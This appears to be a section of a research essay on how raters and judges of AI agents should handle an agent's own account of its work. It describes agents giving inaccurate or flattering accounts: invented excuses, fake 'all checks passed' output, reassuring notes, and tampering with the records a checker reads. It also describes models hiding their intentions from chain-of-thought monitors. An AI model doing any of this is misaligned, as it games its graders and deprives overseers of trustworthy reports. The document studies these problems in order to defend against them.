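Setia and colleagues recommend keeping two separate judges and looking more closely at runs where they disagree. On OS-Harm, the two agreed on 84% of the runs, and 15% of their shared verdicts were wrong. When every run had to get a verdict and an alarm from either judge counted as harm, 20% of the verdicts were wrong. Running two judges costs about 1.7 times as much per run as running one judge with both kinds of evidence. The state-only judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs, although none of those contained a harm.

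The study is small. It used one agent model per collection and didn't repeat the judging to see whether verdicts were stable.

A further test kept the agent's command and its effects the same and changed only the wording around them. The trajectory-only judge caught the harm in four of six runs when the task included a request to confirm compliance, but in one of six when the task also included a statement that the action was authorised. The state-only judge caught it in all six runs of every version.

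This is weak evidence for withholding an agent's account. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and the wording that seemed to matter, a statement about authorisation, came from whoever wrote the task. Asking the agent to say more about its own work without that statement didn't make the trajectory-only judge worse. The judge that saw both kinds of evidence caught the harm every time. In these few runs, being able to inspect the environment seems to have been enough, even when the judge could read the agent's account.

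### What withholding costs

An honest account helps a rater recognise good work. *Gaming the Judge* reports that removing the agents' ordinary, unaltered reasoning lowered recall for many of the judges, by up to 13 points for o4-mini. The paper suggests that the judges could no longer interpret the actions. For example, the record of a web task may show only that the agent typed some words into element 1604, and the rater learns from the reasoning that this was the shop's search box.

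Whether withholding reduces errors depends on how often the agent succeeds. If p is the success rate, withholding reduces the total number of errors when

(1 − p) × rise in false passes from the account > p × loss of recall from removing it

Invented excuses raised the false-pass rate by about 8 points for both Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. If 40% of runs succeed (p = 0.4), withholding the agent's account avoids 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 errors per 100 runs by removing that rise, but adds 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 errors by lowering recall 13 points. On this comparison, withholding is slightly worse.

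| Success rate | False passes avoided per 100 runs | Successes newly missed per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 11.7 |

The two kinds of error balance at a success rate of 38%. This break-even point rises if the agent's account is more persuasive. False claims of progress raised GPT-4o's false-pass rate by 27 points, and preventing an increase that large would be worth a 13-point loss of recall up to a success rate of about 67%.

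The table counts all errors equally, which may be reasonable for measuring an agent but is wrong for training one. A false pass that depends on wording teaches the agent to use that wording, while a missed success makes the reward less accurate without favouring any particular message. The earlier rater had a recall of 0.85 and a false-pass rate of 0.15. If it reads excuses and its false-pass rate rises to 0.23, each extra point of real success adds 0.62 points of reward. If it can't read them and its recall falls to 0.72, each extra point adds 0.57. The agent would learn a little more slowly from honest work, but excuses would not increase its reward. For training, withholding the agent's account is therefore probably worthwhile even at a 40% success rate.

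The calculation also assumes that every failed run contains a persuasive excuse. If only a quarter did, withholding would avoid 1.2 errors instead of 4.8, although training on a rater that reads excuses could make excuses more common. But the 13-point loss was the largest among the judges and came from removing all the reasoning. Hiding only the final message would probably cause a smaller loss, because the rater could still read why the agent took each step.

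There are also no results for ordinary failures, in which the agent offers no excuse. The researchers suspect that their countermeasures mostly made judges stricter. If so, judges should pass fewer of these failures too, which would count in favour of withholding the agent's account.

Setia and colleagues also had their judges decide whether agents had completed the OS-Harm tasks, and here seeing the trajectory seemed to help. GPT-4.1's verdicts matched the human labels 76% of the time when it saw only the state and 84% when it also saw the trajectory. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 83% and 87%. The GPT-4.1 difference could be due to chance. The human labels were also based on the trajectories, which may favour a judge that reads them.

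### Text that gets through anyway

Some of the agent's writing remains after its final message is removed. The refund agent might fill in the payment form's "reason" field with "standard rate used because the order system timed out". A coding agent can put a similar excuse in a code comment or in a commit message, the note saved with each code change. Tool output can also contain the agent's words. If the agent runs a command that just prints "all checks passed", the scaffold records that sentence as output, although no check took place.

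A rater who sees only the final state may also see the agent's account, because the agent may have left a note in a folder the rater inspects. Existing experiments provide little evidence about this. The web agents in *Gaming the Judge* couldn't alter their environment. In the wording test by Setia and colleagues, the final environment was identical in every version, so the agent's account can't have been saved in a file. The state-only judge's perfect record in that test therefore doesn't show how it would react to a reassuring note.

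Software can delete comments and free-text fields before the rater sees them, much as Canale and Soulis removed stated reasons from proposed corrections. This works well for a payment, where the amount matters and the stated reason usually doesn't. If comments are part of what the user wanted from code, a developer could score the program by running tests and have someone rate the comments separately.

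A developer can check for leaks by adding a unique made-up word to the agent's final message and searching the rater's input for it, which catches mistakes in the filtering software. To find out whether the agent's remaining text affects raters' scores, the developer can give them two copies of a run that differ only in that text and compare the scores.

Withholding the agent's account also can't stop the agent from tampering with the remaining evidence. If only the final state counts, an agent may learn to make that state look right, for instance by editing the record that the checker reads.

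### When the explanation is the product

Sometimes the explanation is what the user asked for, so withholding it leaves raters with nothing to score. This is true of a diagnosis of why a website went down, and of the summary of return policies in Kovuru and Jannu's examples.

One option is to separate the agent's answer from its account of how it produced the answer. For example, an agent investigating an outage puts its diagnosis in one file and remarks about its own work in another, and the rater opens only the diagnosis. But the agent can move its excuses into the diagnosis ("the logs were incomplete, so the cause is uncertain"), and some of them will be useful, because a good outage report should mention missing logs. No filter is likely to remove every excuse without also removing some honest caveats.

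Scoring the content against something the agent didn't write is safer. A developer can cause the outage on purpose and check whether the agent diagnosed the planted fault. For the return policies, the rater can compare each statement in the summary with the two original pages. Wording may still affect how much the rater likes the report, but should have less influence on whether the rater accepts a false statement.

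### Verdict first, explanation second

Withholding the agent's account from raters removes an incentive to lie but doesn't reward accuracy. If nobody scores the final message, the agent isn't penalized for a false account of the refund. If the developer trains the agent to imitate runs that passed, the training data will contain few reports on failed work, so the agent may get worse at writing them.

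Staged disclosure deals with this by scoring the work and the account in a fixed order:

1. The rater sees the request and the evidence, without the agent's account, and records a verdict on the task.
2. Software locks that verdict and then opens the account.
3. The rater checks the account's claims against the log and gives a separate score for reporting.
4. If the account points to evidence that the rater overlooked, the rater may add a revised verdict that cites the evidence. Both verdicts stay on file.

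Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called sequential unmasking. A DNA examiner interprets the crime scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile, because knowing the profile can affect how the examiner reads an unclear sample. One version lets the examiner revise the first reading afterwards but requires a record of the change.

In the refund case, the rater would fail the run because the amount was wrong. After opening the message, the rater would find the timeout in the log and mark the causal claim as not checkable. The reporting score could also reflect that the message left out the successful retry.

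The fixed order protects only the locked verdict, which the rater gives before opening the account. After reading a persuasive account, the rater may look only for evidence of success and not of failure, so training on revised verdicts could again reward the agent for persuasive wording. It seems better to train on the locked verdict and use revised ones for evaluation, where they could recover some successes that the rater missed. The reporting score should depend on the checked claims instead of a general impression, or raters may just reward humility.

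The two stages should be separate calls when the judge is a model, and the interface has to enforce their order when the raters are people. Kovuru and Jannu's server already hides the agents' names until the judge votes, and it could also hide final messages when they aren't part of the task. Setia and colleagues measured a drop in evidence-gathering that gives good reason to expect more careful first verdicts from this order, but their experiment didn't include a second stage.

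### OpenAI's rule for graders

OpenAI recommends hiding a model's chain of thought (its step-by-step reasoning) from automated graders for a different reason, which is to prevent models from evading systems that monitor the chain of thought. The recommendation, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is one of the early guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

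These monitors read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model's reasoning may contain information that its outputs are rewarded for hiding, such as an intention to misbehave. If graders scored the reasoning too, the model could get more reward by leaving that information out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that omits it.

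Withholding an agent's excuse from raters keeps it from influencing the score. OpenAI's guideline is meant to keep scoring from influencing what the agent writes. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the grader serves both aims. But the guideline, as The Indian Express reports it, mentions only the reasoning, so a grader that follows it could still read the final message and reward an excuse there. The guidelines also don't apply to models in use after training.

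If graders see the message but not the reasoning, the reasoning may become a useful check on the message. The refund agent might learn to blame timeouts in its final message while still writing at step 14 that it was using the rate from the old policy. Hiding the reasoning from graders is only a partial protection, because the same model writes both texts and may carry habits from one to the other.

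The rule is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had accidentally been given the models' reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. The reviewer assessed the evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Scores look ordinary even when a grader receives the reasoning by mistake, so a developer has to check what each grader received.
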